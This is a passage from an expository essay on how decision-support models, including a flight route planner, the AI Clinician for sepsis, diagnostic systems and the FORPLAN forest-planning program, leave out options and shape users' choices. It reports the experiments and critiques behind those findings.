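*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) looked more closely at the effect of knowledge in four experiments. In the first, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but they still didn't correct fully for the missing branches. This fits the mechanics' results.

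In the second experiment, people who came up with only a few reasons for the failure gave the catch-all a *larger* share than people who came up with many. Producing a long list is hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that not much else could go wrong. In the last two experiments, this feeling of difficulty mainly influenced people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the content of what they remembered.

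A council that asks residents to write down ten alternatives to a levee could make some of them more confident in levees, because residents who are struggling by the seventh may conclude that no good ones are left. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments were about causes rather than actions and nobody in them had to choose anything. But it's a reason to be careful with the obvious remedy of telling people to think harder.

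### What people miss without a list

People overlook options even without a list, so a list isn't to blame for every option its users miss. If the council members would have thought only of a levee and sandbags, a model with six actions gives them a wider choice.

Charles Gettys, a psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, led a three-year research programme for the US Office of Naval Research on how people come up with actions and foresee their results. He called these "predecision processes" in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* because they happen before anyone compares the options. In the studies of "act generation", people received a realistic problem and had to come up with actions worth considering.

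*Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* reports that college students rarely produced all the actions worth considering, and that several studies repeated the result. In one of them, offering students substantial amounts of money improved neither the number nor the quality of the actions they produced, so laziness is probably not the explanation.

"Rarely all" is a demanding standard, though, because a student who finds nineteen of twenty good actions fails it, as does one who finds only two. It matters much more to the council whether the best action is among the missing ones. The participants were also college students rather than flood engineers, and *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* tested whether experts do better. Most but not all later studies have found that expertise makes little difference on tasks like these.

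More recently, Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) studied "value generalization" as an explanation for which actions come to mind. People use what has been rewarding in the past to predict which actions will be rewarding now. This makes their search efficient but leads to predictable failures. For example, an engineer whose levees have always been well received will think of another levee. If the last proposal to move people ended in shouting at a public meeting, relocation may not occur to the engineer on a river where it is the best plan.

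A list made by someone with different experience could help the user, or it could replace the user's own search altogether. To find out which happens, researchers need to give people the same problem with and without a computer's suggestions.

### Thirty pilots and a route planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, ran an experiment with 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. Each had to decide what an aircraft in flight should do about bad weather ahead. They used a program that showed the weather, the current route and up to four alternative plans on a map, and calculated fuel and arrival times.

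Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on one navigation point after another. The constraints version added a search tool that let pilots set maximum levels of turbulence and rain and request the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version kept these features and also displayed a suggested route at the start, chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

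Pilots can normally ask air traffic control for permission to fly straight from one point to another, but every version of the program allowed only routes along the established airways. Layton and colleagues considered this a slight restriction and didn't test its effect. Within the airway network, pilots using any version could draw any route, including routes the program would never suggest.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. The table gives the number of pilots out of ten. "Explored" means the pilot put specific routes on the screen from more than one class, such as one passing north of a storm and one passing south.

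| Case and result | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: explored more than one class | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: chose the program's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2: explored more than one class | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 2: chose the faster northern side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3: explored more than one class | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 3: chose the program's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4: explored more than one class | 6 | 5 | 9 |
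| 4: chose the northern side | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Case 1 is the clearest evidence that a suggestion can narrow a search. A line of thunderstorms blocked the flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, and all 30 pilots went north of it. But none of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program tried a southern route on the screen, and only two of them tried more than one specific route, compared with six of the ten sketching pilots.

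This measure may miss some thinking. One pilot with the automatic version talked about the tailwinds to the south but never drew a southern route, so he counted as having explored only one class.

Six of the sketching pilots also flew further north than the program suggested, which kept them further away from the storm. Layton and colleagues traced this to the moment when the sketching pilots had to pick the next leg and one option turned south, close to the storm's forecast position. The pilots zoomed in to choose, saw how close it was, and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Eighteen of the other 20 pilots looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine.

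Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The pilots who received suggestions accepted the forecast because their version of the software never led them to the close-up that would have made them doubt it, not because they were especially trusting.

The researchers had overlooked the same thing. They expected suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, and built Case 3 around that idea, but didn't notice that it applied to Case 1 until they saw the results.

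The narrower search did no harm in Case 1, because all the main northern routes were reasonable. Two pilots who sketched their own routes did worse than the program because they turned off the original route too late and used more fuel.

### When the suggestion helped

Case 2 is the strongest evidence in the program's favor. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the pilots could pass a storm to the north or the south. The southern storm cell looked smaller, but the southern route had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Nearly everyone who could get a route from the program went north.

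The sketching pilots explored more in this case too, and eight of the ten put both northern and southern routes on the screen. But three of them never opened the wind display, so they didn't know what was wrong with the southern side. One sketched a southern route, checked it for turbulence and took it without trying anything else. Thinking of more options is useful only if people can also tell which are good, and software is often better at judging them.

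Pilots' choices in Case 4 differed little between the versions. A single storm lay near Dallas, on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The northern route was three minutes faster and used about 2% less fuel, but the storm was drifting toward it. A third of the pilots thought the southern route's extra safety was worth the added time and fuel. Seven pilots with the automatic version chose the northern route, against five with each of the other versions, a difference that could easily be chance.

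Layton and colleagues noted that this case had fewer plausible routes, which may explain why the suggestion mattered less. They also concluded that pilots should be able to create their own alternatives even when the computer offers some, because the pilots disagreed about the trade-off and nobody could say objectively who was right.

### When the suggestion was bad

Layton and colleagues designed Case 3 so that the program would make a mistake. Thunderstorms were scattered along the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio, and the program treated the forecast as certain. In the terms used for the flood model, it had no state variable for the forecast's reliability, so it could not distinguish a storm that would almost certainly stay put from one that might well move.

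With its strictest settings, the program recommended an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, it recommended a better route to the west. Pilots using the automatic version saw the eastern route first.

Four pilots with the automatic version chose the eastward plan, compared with three with the constraints version and one with the sketching version. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same pilots by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one design made four times as many pilots accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the software made no difference, and five of the 20 pilots in the automatic and sketching groups would have gone east with either version, random assignment would still have put at least four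 of those five in the automatic group about 15% of the time. The comparison is therefore suggestive, but weak evidence on its own.

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one class of route rather than just accepting what they saw, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three with the constraints version. Several pilots with the automatic version looked at the western route and rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They then went back to the eastern route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. At least one of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

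The suggestion had become the default. The western route had to pass a test, and the eastern route won when it failed.

People could also make this mistake on their own. The sketching pilot who went east had compared only the next two or three legs at each point, and each choice took him further towards the two storms. He too said later that the western route was clearly better. Another sketching pilot flew all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Requiring people to sketch their own routes helped most of them avoid the program's mistake, but some made mistakes of their own.

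Over all four cases, pilots explored more than one class of route on 23 of 40 occasions with the sketching version, 13 with the constraints version and 22 with the automatic one. Automatic suggestions therefore don't seem to narrow the search in general. The way the researchers counted may partly explain this result. A pilot who starts with an eastern route already on the screen probably has to add only one western route to be counted as exploring more than one class, while a sketching pilot has to draw both.

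The number of automatic-version pilots who explored more than one class rose from none in the first case to four in the second and nine in each of the next two. The later cases may have made them more suspicious, or they may have learned to check the suggestions. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone did the cases in the same order.

The constraints version had the lowest total, although its users saw a suggestion only when they asked for one. One of them looked at the weather in Case 1, decided to go north, and only then asked the program for a route. It gave him a northern one, and he said it was about what he had in mind. People who consult software after making up their minds may mostly get a more detailed version of their own idea.

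*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* reports the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Dispatchers plan flights from the ground, so they are as likely as pilots to use such a program. Smith and colleagues concluded from both groups that an early suggestion can change how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the alternatives. A poor suggestion can push people strongly towards a poor decision. Testing a second profession makes this more convincing, but both groups used the same program, so the result may still depend on its design.

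The program was also a route finder from the early 1990s that showed one route on a map and couldn't answer questions about it. An assistant that offers several plans and answers questions about them might narrow people's thinking less, or it might be more persuasive in narrowing it. The percentages from these pilots therefore don't apply to such an assistant.

### A bad entry and a missing one

The program's suggestion of the poor eastern route is not evidence about omitted options, because the pilots could draw the better western route in every version. The program gave bad advice because it lacked a state variable, and most pilots chose something other than its suggestion. Those who followed it gave too much weight to an option on the screen. A warning about nearby storms might have changed their minds.

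A warning of this kind wouldn't help the council, because the levees on its list may all be sound. The fault-tree experiments are closer to the council's problem, since the students had to allow for something they hadn't been shown, but they only had to give it a number, without working out what it was.

Layton and colleagues suggested that the program should show the best route from each class, for instance one north and one south of a storm, so that pilots would have to compare them. But they cautioned that pilots might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one that the program had also missed. This warning is the closest they came to the council's problem, but none of their four cases tested it.

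A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would give one group of engineers a flood model that can't represent the best available plan, give a second group the same maps and records but no model, and count how many people in each group proposed the plan. A third group, with a model that includes the plan, would show whether people recognize its value when they see it. If the first two groups proposed the plan equally often, the incomplete model would have had no effect on whether people found it, and those who missed it would have done so because of the ordinary difficulty of thinking of options.

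## Treatments and diagnoses that clinical models cannot name

Reading a model's list of actions is a simple way to find the options it omits. This works well in medicine because researchers often publish clinical models in enough detail for anyone to check what the models can recommend.

The best-known example concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection inflames and damages its own organs. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the leading cause of death in US hospitals. Doctors treat the infection, usually with antibiotics. They also give fluids through a vein and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Nobody knows the best doses for a given patient, and practice varies widely.

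### The AI Clinician

In 2018 a team led by Matthieu Komorowski published the AI Clinician, which learned from the records of past intensive-care patients how to choose these doses. It is a Markov decision process, the kind of model that Halpern and colleagues used to study the search for missing actions. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) criticizes the program and explains how it works. The program has the following parts.

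| Part of the ontology | In the AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| States | 750 groups of similar patients, based on vital signs, laboratory results and background facts |
| Time step | 4 hours |
| Action space | 25 combinations: 5 levels of fluid and 5 levels of vasopressor |
| Outcome category | Survival for 90 days (+100) or death (-100) |

A clustering algorithm formed the 750 groups. For each group and each of the 25 actions, the designers used the records to calculate how often patients moved to each of the other groups over the next four hours. The program then calculated which action in each group gave the best long-run chance of survival. The resulting lookup table has one recommended action per group.

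### Following one patient

Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the program using the records of 18,143 more recent patients and showed its advice on four of them to intensive-care clinicians. One patient, given the pseudonym Loretta Sturtevant, was a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and poor kidney function who had already received some fluid.

The program summarizes her last four hours as one set of numbers, assigns her to the most similar group, and then treats her exactly like everyone else in that group. It looks up the action with the highest value, which is a vasopressor and 75 ml of fluid over the next four hours. It repeats this process every four hours.

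One doctor disagreed with both parts of this advice. He thought her high blood sugar was making her lose a lot of fluid in her urine, so she needed more than 75 ml, and he would certainly not have started a vasopressor. Another clinician said a dose this small was "like sprinkling water on her". Guidelines suggest about 30 ml per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg person. The program's fluid dose levels were low because its designers had divided the recorded doses into groups of roughly equal size, and patients received little fluid in most four-hour periods.

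The program can't recommend starting an antibiotic or changing one that isn't working. It also can't recommend removing the source of the infection, for example by draining an abscess or taking out an infected catheter. Jeter and colleagues point out that fluids and vasopressors don't treat the underlying causes of sepsis. The designers also converted the fluids and drugs to common scales, so the program can't choose between vasopressors.

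The program also can't recommend gathering more information, because its action space contains only doses. For example, a doctor who isn't sure whether a patient needs fluid can raise the patient's legs, which briefly sends more blood to the heart, and see how the body responds.

Some missing options are plans that use only the listed treatments. One clinician in the study wanted to give fluid first and add a vasopressor within a couple of hours if the fluid didn't help. The program can't express this plan because it chooses both doses at once and then makes no new recommendation for four hours. If Loretta's blood pressure collapses after twenty minutes, the next recommendation is still more than three and a half hours away.

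The AI Clinician's published design shows that it can't recommend an antibiotic, but not that this omission harmed anyone. Doctors give antibiotics for sepsis whether or not a dosing program includes them, and a program that advises only on doses may be useful if everyone understands its limits. When Sivaraman and colleagues wrote about the AI Clinician, nobody had yet tested it on patients during treatment. To show harm, researchers would need to find doctors who neglected other treatments or diagnoses because the program kept their attention on fluids and vasopressors.

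Omitted treatments can still distort a model's estimates. The patients in the records also received antibiotics and operations, whose effects are mixed into the model's estimates of what each dose does. If doctors who were quick to give vasopressors were also quick to give antibiotics, the estimated benefit of vasopressors may include lives that antibiotics saved.

A standard check would not reveal this omission. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a 2019 reply to Jeter and colleagues, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used the model to simulate 2.5 million patient histories in which doctors chose doses as they had in the records. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, and the real one was 22.5%. The match is close, but a model that leaves out antibiotics can predict the average death rate very well as long as doctors keep giving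 them as before.

### Why the designers kept the list short

For safety, Komorowski and colleagues limited the program to "decisions made relatively frequently by human clinicians". They hoped it would reduce the huge variation in sepsis care and leave doctors with "a more rational set of choices". On this view, a short list of options is one of the program's benefits.

Programs like the AI Clinician normally learn by trial and error, which would be unethical with patients. The AI Clinician had to learn from what doctors had already done, so it needed data on every action it evaluated.

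A longer list of actions leaves fewer examples of each, as a rough calculation shows. Patients in the original data stayed for an average of about 14 time steps. If the 18,143 patients in the rebuilt version stayed about as long, their records contain about 260,000 steps. The 750 states and 25 actions form 18,750 pairs, so each pair has about 14 examples on average. Adding antibiotics with five options would multiply the number of pairs by five and leave an average of fewer than three examples for each. Many pairs would have none, since doctors don't spread their choices evenly.

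The lack of examples also makes it hard to check a recommendation. To estimate how well patients would have done under the program, researchers weight each past patient by how closely the doctors' treatment matched the program's advice. Patients who received very different treatment get almost no weight. If the program recommends something that doctors never did, researchers have no patients on whom to base the estimate.

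Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors had taken the recommended action. They concluded that the program doesn't suggest decisions that doctors almost never make. But with 25 actions to choose from, the average action has a share of 4%, so 5% is barely above average and a generous threshold for "relatively frequently." In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, the recommended action was at or below 5%, though some of those states may contain few patients.

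They were more modest about the program as a whole, which they described as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

### Ventilator settings that nobody had used

In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a similar restriction to mechanical ventilators, which breathe for patients who can't breathe on their own. A doctor has to choose six settings, including the breathing rate, the volume of each breath and the percentage of oxygen. Clinicians on the project divided each setting into ranges, which gave 26,880 possible combinations. Yousuf and colleagues kept the 1,870 that occurred in their data, about 7%.

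They argued that doctors avoid dangerous combinations, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen, which could starve the organs. Excluding every combination absent from the records would therefore, they argued, exclude the dangerous ones too. They also argued that a learning program can't estimate the effect of a combination that never occurs in its data, so it may greatly overestimate the benefit and recommend the combination. Leaving the combination off the program's list prevents this mistake.

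This is a strong argument for caution, but a combination can also be missing because doctors never thought of it or rarely use it, not because it is dangerous. If doctors use a combination once in every 10,000 records on average, a database of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of not containing it. With 26,880 combinations, some sensible ones will probably be missing by chance.

The rule also allows some dangerous choices, because it keeps every combination that occurs anywhere in the data. A setting that suited one unusual patient remains an option for every other patient, and the learning algorithm needs another way to avoid recommending it to them.

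Such a rule can preserve old habits in the order of sepsis treatments. Under the guidelines, doctors give fluid first and add vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. Sivaraman and colleagues mention some evidence that starting vasopressors early could help, and say that expert opinion is moving that way. If everyone in a hospital had followed the guidelines, a program limited to that hospital's common decisions could only have recommended fluid first. The AI Clinician recommended higher vasopressor doses and less fluid than doctors gave on average, but it could do so only because some doctors had already treated patients that way.

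Letting the program guess would be worse, because it might overestimate an untried treatment, as the engineers did with the inflatable barrier. A clinical trial is a much better way to find out whether a rare treatment works. The restriction is therefore a sensible rule for what a program may recommend on its own. It misleads only if people assume the list contains every treatment worth considering, because the list leaves out both lethal settings and promising ones that nobody has tried.

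### Deciding which results count

The AI Clinician scores treatments only by survival, so it rates two treatments equally if they keep the same number of patients alive, even if one leaves more survivors with permanent kidney damage.

Jeter and colleagues objected that the program received no credit for keeping blood pressure at a healthy level, so it could not learn the direct connection between low pressure and the need for treatment. Komorowski and colleagues had left this credit out deliberately, because earlier trials had found no difference in death rates between blood pressure targets and there was evidence that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. They added that experienced clinicians often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". These are good reasons to leave blood pressure out, but they don't apply to permanent kidney damage,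 which patients care about for its own sake.

Yousuf and colleagues, by contrast, considered survival a poor measure of ventilator care because it depends so much on the patient's underlying disease. Their program mainly counts days alive without a ventilator during roughly the first month. If two patients survive, one after 10 days on the machine and the other after 20, a program that counts only survival scores them equally, but theirs scores the first higher. It also gives credit for keeping seven measurements, such as blood acidity and heart rate, within ranges that doctors consider safe.

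### What four-hour steps conceal

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four-hour steps were "quite coarse" and called them an initial compromise. Shorter steps would capture sudden changes better, but each would contain fewer new measurements. Other researchers mostly kept four-hour steps anyway. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) list thirteen sepsis studies and record ten as using only four-hour steps. The correct number is nine, because one of the ten, by Jeter and colleagues, used one-hour steps.

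Jeter and colleagues explained that long time steps can distort what a program learns. Suppose a patient's blood pressure plummets, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within one four-hour step. The summary of that step may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, from which the program could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

Jeter and colleagues also showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version of the program recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence about the original program because, as Komorowski and colleagues replied, it came from a single patient and a different model, which Jeter and colleagues had trained only on people who received both treatments.

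Sun and Tang trained programs with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. They scaled the fluid doses to the step length and excluded actions that doctors rarely took in similar situations. They estimated what doctors usually do in two ways: with a fixed comparison to similar cases, and with a neural network trained alongside the program.

The table shows each program's estimated value when tested on data divided into one-hour steps. Survival counts as 100 and death as 0. The doctors' own value was 94.1. The numbers in parentheses are effective sample sizes, which indicate how many patients each estimate is based on after weighting.

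| Step used in training | Fixed comparison | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 95.7 (160) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 93.8 (68) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 90.6 (30) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 96.4 (16) |

Sun and Tang concluded that one-hour and two-hour steps with the fixed comparison gave the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence for this is modest. Four-hour steps have the highest value in the table, though it is based on few patients, and the pattern is quite different with the neural network. The test set contained about 2,750 stays, but most had so little weight that each estimate depends on the equivalent of 16 to 160 stays. Sun and Tang also had to leave out stays shorter than eight hours, which may have removed some of the patients who got worse fastest.

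A newer study, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026), could test programs by letting them make decisions because its patients were simulated. Frost and colleagues began with data from real intensive-care patients on insulin. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 1 pm and raises the insulin dose at 1.10. If a program divides the day at noon and 4 pm, both events fall in the same period. Researchers often match the treatment in one period with measurements from the period before, so that the program can't use measurements taken after the treatment. The higher dose then appears to follow the morning's normal blood sugar, and the high reading appears to come after the dose. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of the real-patient pairs in which a measurement led to a change of dose.

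They then trained three kinds of learning program on records from 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The records came from another program that acted as the doctor and made decisions at irregular intervals. All the programs trained on four-hour summaries did worse than this simulated doctor, and up to 60% worse than programs trained on the original records. But the usual calculation from past data predicted that programs trained on two-hour or four-hour summaries would do 1.5 to 3 times as well as they did. A hospital that relied on this calculation could choose a bad program for a trial.

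Cutting the records into ten-minute steps didn't solve the problem either. Programs trained this way learned a pattern of one decision every ten minutes, and did worse than programs trained on the real intervals. Keeping the true times seems to matter more than shortening the steps.

These percentages may not apply to the AI Clinician. Frost and colleagues studied insulin, and the algorithms they tested learn without a table of state changes like the AI Clinician's. Their simulated doctor also made decisions at random times, whereas real doctors come back sooner when a patient looks worse. The results still give a reason to distrust estimates like Sun and Tang's, which also come from past data divided into fixed time steps. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had converted their data to regular intervals, and only three had tested their programs in prospective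 trials with people.

### What 24 clinicians did with the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients on screen, including Loretta. The clinicians treated one without advice and the other three with increasingly detailed advice from the rebuilt AI Clinician. The researchers chose cases in which the program's advice differed from what doctors most often did.

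The advice changed few decisions. Clinicians made the same choice as the program in 33% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in about 42% when they saw it. The researchers detected no influence on seven of the clinicians. Twelve, the largest group, accepted only parts of the advice, for example the fluid but not the vasopressor. Three either followed a recommendation completely or ignored it, depending on how sure they felt, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

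Eleven clinicians volunteered that they would next gather more information at the bedside, usually with an examination, a leg raise or an ultrasound scan. One said this would give him one or two better pieces of data than the program had. These clinicians clearly remembered options outside the list. The other thirteen may have had the same idea without mentioning it.

The researchers' own form also offered clinicians at most three answers for each treatment: begin or increase it, end or decrease it, or leave it unchanged. Sivaraman and colleagues did this to capture the main decision and make the results easier to analyse. But nobody could answer "do an ultrasound first" or "give fluid now and a vasopressor in two hours if she needs it". The study recorded these plans only because clinicians talked while they filled in the form. If the researchers had kept only the completed forms, waiting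 two hours before giving a vasopressor would have looked like rejecting it.

The study was not designed to test whether the program made people think of fewer options. The participants were trained clinicians who judged the program on cases picked because it often contradicted them. A tired junior doctor who mostly agrees with a program might think much less about what it leaves out.

The clinicians also found it useful to see several options. The program often gave several actions similar values, which is one reason some later algorithms return a set of treatments instead of a single best one. But all five options on the clinicians' screens came from the same 25 actions.

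### Missing diseases and badly ranked ones

A traditional diagnostic program compares the patient's symptoms and test results with the disease profiles in its knowledge base and ranks the diseases that fit. Like the program in Denning's example, it can't name a disease that has no profile.

In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 difficult cases, which were based on real patients and summarized by ten expert clinicians. The programs' lists included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program.

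A program can miss a diagnosis because the disease is absent from its knowledge base or because it ranks the disease too low to appear, so absent diseases may not fully explain the miss rates of 29% to 48%. *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996) re-examined the same cases and recorded whether each disease was in each knowledge base. All four programs did better when it was, but this doesn't show how many misses were due to absent diseases.

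Poor ranking was a large problem. According to *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, the correct disease was among the top five or ten suggestions in only about 35% to 45% of cases. In many others, the program listed the correct disease so far down that a busy doctor might never have reached it.

A more recent test separates diagnoses missing from a system from those it ranks too low. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) tested DXplain on 36 difficult, unpublished cases. By then it had more than 2,680 disease profiles, including all 36 correct diagnoses. It still left nine of the correct diagnoses out of its top 25, whichever version of the case the researchers entered.

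The program could name the correct disease in all nine of these failures, but errors in how it related diseases to findings kept the disease off its list. In several cases the patient had a rare disease with vague symptoms, and the program favoured common diseases that fitted about as well. In another, the program's profile of cryoglobulinemia, a blood disorder, lacked one of the patient's laboratory findings. In yet another, a patient had three weeks of chest pain from a tear in the aorta, and the program gave too much weight to the idea that such tears don't last that long.

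Missing diseases can be a serious problem in less mature programs. *A Novel Diagnostic Decision Support System for Medical Professionals* describes a prototype whose knowledge base covered 61% of the confirmed diagnoses at a first visit and 70% at a second, even with half credit for profiles that were less specific than the doctor's diagnosis. Every case also included findings that users couldn't enter, and the prototype had no place for a patient's medications or earlier illnesses. These missing state variables could have kept the prototype from finding the right diagnosis even when the disease had a profile.

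The 1994 test also produced strong evidence in favour of closed lists. On average, each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts considered relevant but hadn't thought of, even though the programs omitted more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' own list. However, only 19% to 37% of the suggested diagnoses were relevant, so a doctor would have had to read through many irrelevant ones to find those two.

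Large language models have since taken over much of this role. They accept ordinary text, so nobody has to translate the patient's symptoms into a fixed vocabulary, and they can name diseases for which nobody has written a profile. Feldman and colleagues, some of whom develop DXplain, gave the same 36 cases to the March 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis in 24 cases and Gemini in 22, compared with 27 for DXplain, but the differences were not statistically significant. Much stronger models have since replaced both language models.

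At least one of the language models found the correct diagnosis in six of the nine cases that DXplain missed. Anyone who consulted all three programs would have seen it in 33 of the 36 cases. Using several programs can therefore catch diagnoses that one alone would miss, even when none is much better than the others.

### An alarm set for the wrong time

Many hospitals use programs that warn of sepsis without recommending a treatment. To train one, researchers have to label past patients with the time sepsis began, often using a definition called Sepsis-3. As *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* explains, a patient meets this definition when a suspected infection and evidence of organ damage occur within a set period. An infection counts as suspected if a doctor ordered a blood culture and antibiotics at around the same time.

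A sepsis model trained on a formal definition learns to predict when a patient will meet that definition, but the doctor wants to know when to start treatment. If formal sepsis is the model's only outcome category, the model can't represent a patient who doesn't meet the definition yet but already needs antibiotics.

In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres. The clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the formal onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

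Suppose a patient meets the definition at 7 pm, but the clinicians would have started antibiotics at noon. An alarm at 4 pm would count as three hours early, even though it sounded four hours after the clinicians would have acted. Predicting the formal onset more accurately would not correct this, and could make the delay longer if it moved the alarm closer to 7 pm.

The seven hours is a rough estimate, because the survey used only eight cases. All eight were sepsis, whereas doctors on a ward also see many patients with similar early signs who turn out to have something else, so they may wait longer before treating. The survey also measured only what clinicians recommended, so it doesn't show that patients would have done better with earlier antibiotics.

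Even when the label is late, an alarm can come before doctors act. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a new version of a widely used program from Epic, which makes hospital record systems. Among patients the program correctly identified, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors' orders showed that they had recognized sepsis, depending on the hospital. But these times don't include patients the program missed, and doctors on a busy ward may recognize sepsis later than clinicians who have only a case description to read.

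## Alternatives left out of public planning and court models

Public agencies have used planning models for decades, and they often have to publish reviews of them and respond to critics. These reviews and responses show which alternatives people later found missing, and sometimes why.

A model may omit an alternative because it was unknown when the designers built the model, because they knew about it but couldn't model it, or because a policy excluded it. Only the first reason fits the strict claim that a fixed ontology forecloses options nobody considered. Readers can often tell which reason applies from old documents, such as an early letter proposing the option, notes on a failed attempt to model it, or a contract that ruled it out.

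### How FORPLAN represented a forest

In 1976 the US Congress passed the National Forest Management Act, which set rules for planning the national forests. The Act required the Forest Service to identify land unsuited to growing timber, and generally barred it from selling more timber each year than a forest could supply forever. In December 1979 the agency made a computer program called FORPLAN its main planning tool. Planning became so slow and contentious that Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether the program was helping. OTA's *Technologies for National Forest Planning* (1992) explains how FORPLAN worked.

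FORPLAN used linear programming, a method for finding the mix of activities that scores highest within fixed limits. Planners divided a forest into "analysis areas" of land with similar soil, trees and costs. For each area they wrote "prescriptions", or packages of activities, such as clearcutting and then preparing the ground for natural reseeding. For every prescription in every area, they entered the costs and the outputs, including timber, water and recreation, over a century or more. The program then calculated how many acres to assign to each prescription to get the highest present net value, which is the value of all outputs minus costs, with future amounts counting for less.

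In an invented example, a forest has 1,000 acres of old pine and two possible prescriptions. Clearcutting is worth $400 an acre, and leaving the trees alone is worth $100 an acre because people like to walk there. At least 300 acres must keep their old trees for owls.

```
Choose x (acres clearcut) and y (acres left alone)
to maximize     400x + 100y
subject to      x + y = 1,000
                y >= 300
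```

The best plan clearcuts 700 acres and leaves 300 uncut, for a total of $310,000. If the model included a third prescription, cutting a few trees at a time, and this was worth $300 an acre and left enough old trees for the owls, the best plan would clearcut 700 acres and cut the other 300 selectively, for $370,000. Omitting the prescription therefore costs $60,000.

The omission also overstates the cost of protecting owls. In the short model, protecting one more acre means giving up $400 for $100, a loss of $300. With selective cutting available, the loss is only $100, so people arguing about how much forest to protect would be using a cost three times as high as it should be.

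Real versions were far bigger. *Analytical Tools and Information* (Hoekstra, Alward and colleagues, 1990), part of the Forest Service's own critique of its planning, put the large models at 120,000 to 150,000 decision variables, because every possible timing of every prescription needed its own variable.

### What FORPLAN could not represent

The program's first version had a serious gap in how it represented location. An analysis area did not have to be one piece of land, and planners couldn't specify whether its parts touched. The model therefore couldn't distinguish a single 500-acre clearcut from fifty small ones with the same total area. Treating such different outcomes as the same is a form of state aggregation, and it matters here because deer, streams and views depend heavily on where the cutting happens. The second version allowed some spatial detail, but each addition made the model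 larger and more expensive to run.

Linear programming also treats relationships as continuous and reversible and leaves out risk. In such a model, if cutting 100 acres washes a little soil into a stream, cutting 200 acres washes in twice as much. Planners could approximate some curves, but the method could not properly represent a threshold beyond which the stream's fish never return.

Some values entered FORPLAN only as limits. OTA pointed out that the model gave no credit for exceeding a required level of protection. Likewise, in the invented forest, the 301st acre of owl habitat counts only as lost timber. Analysts could have calculated the price of each limit, but they seldom did because it took time and money.

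Hoekstra and colleagues surveyed how the forests had handled 347 outputs:

| Treatment | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Included in FORPLAN | 143 | 41% |
| Modeled separately | 90 | 26% |
| Only discussed in the planning documents | 52 | 15% |
| Not analyzed at all | 62 | 18% |

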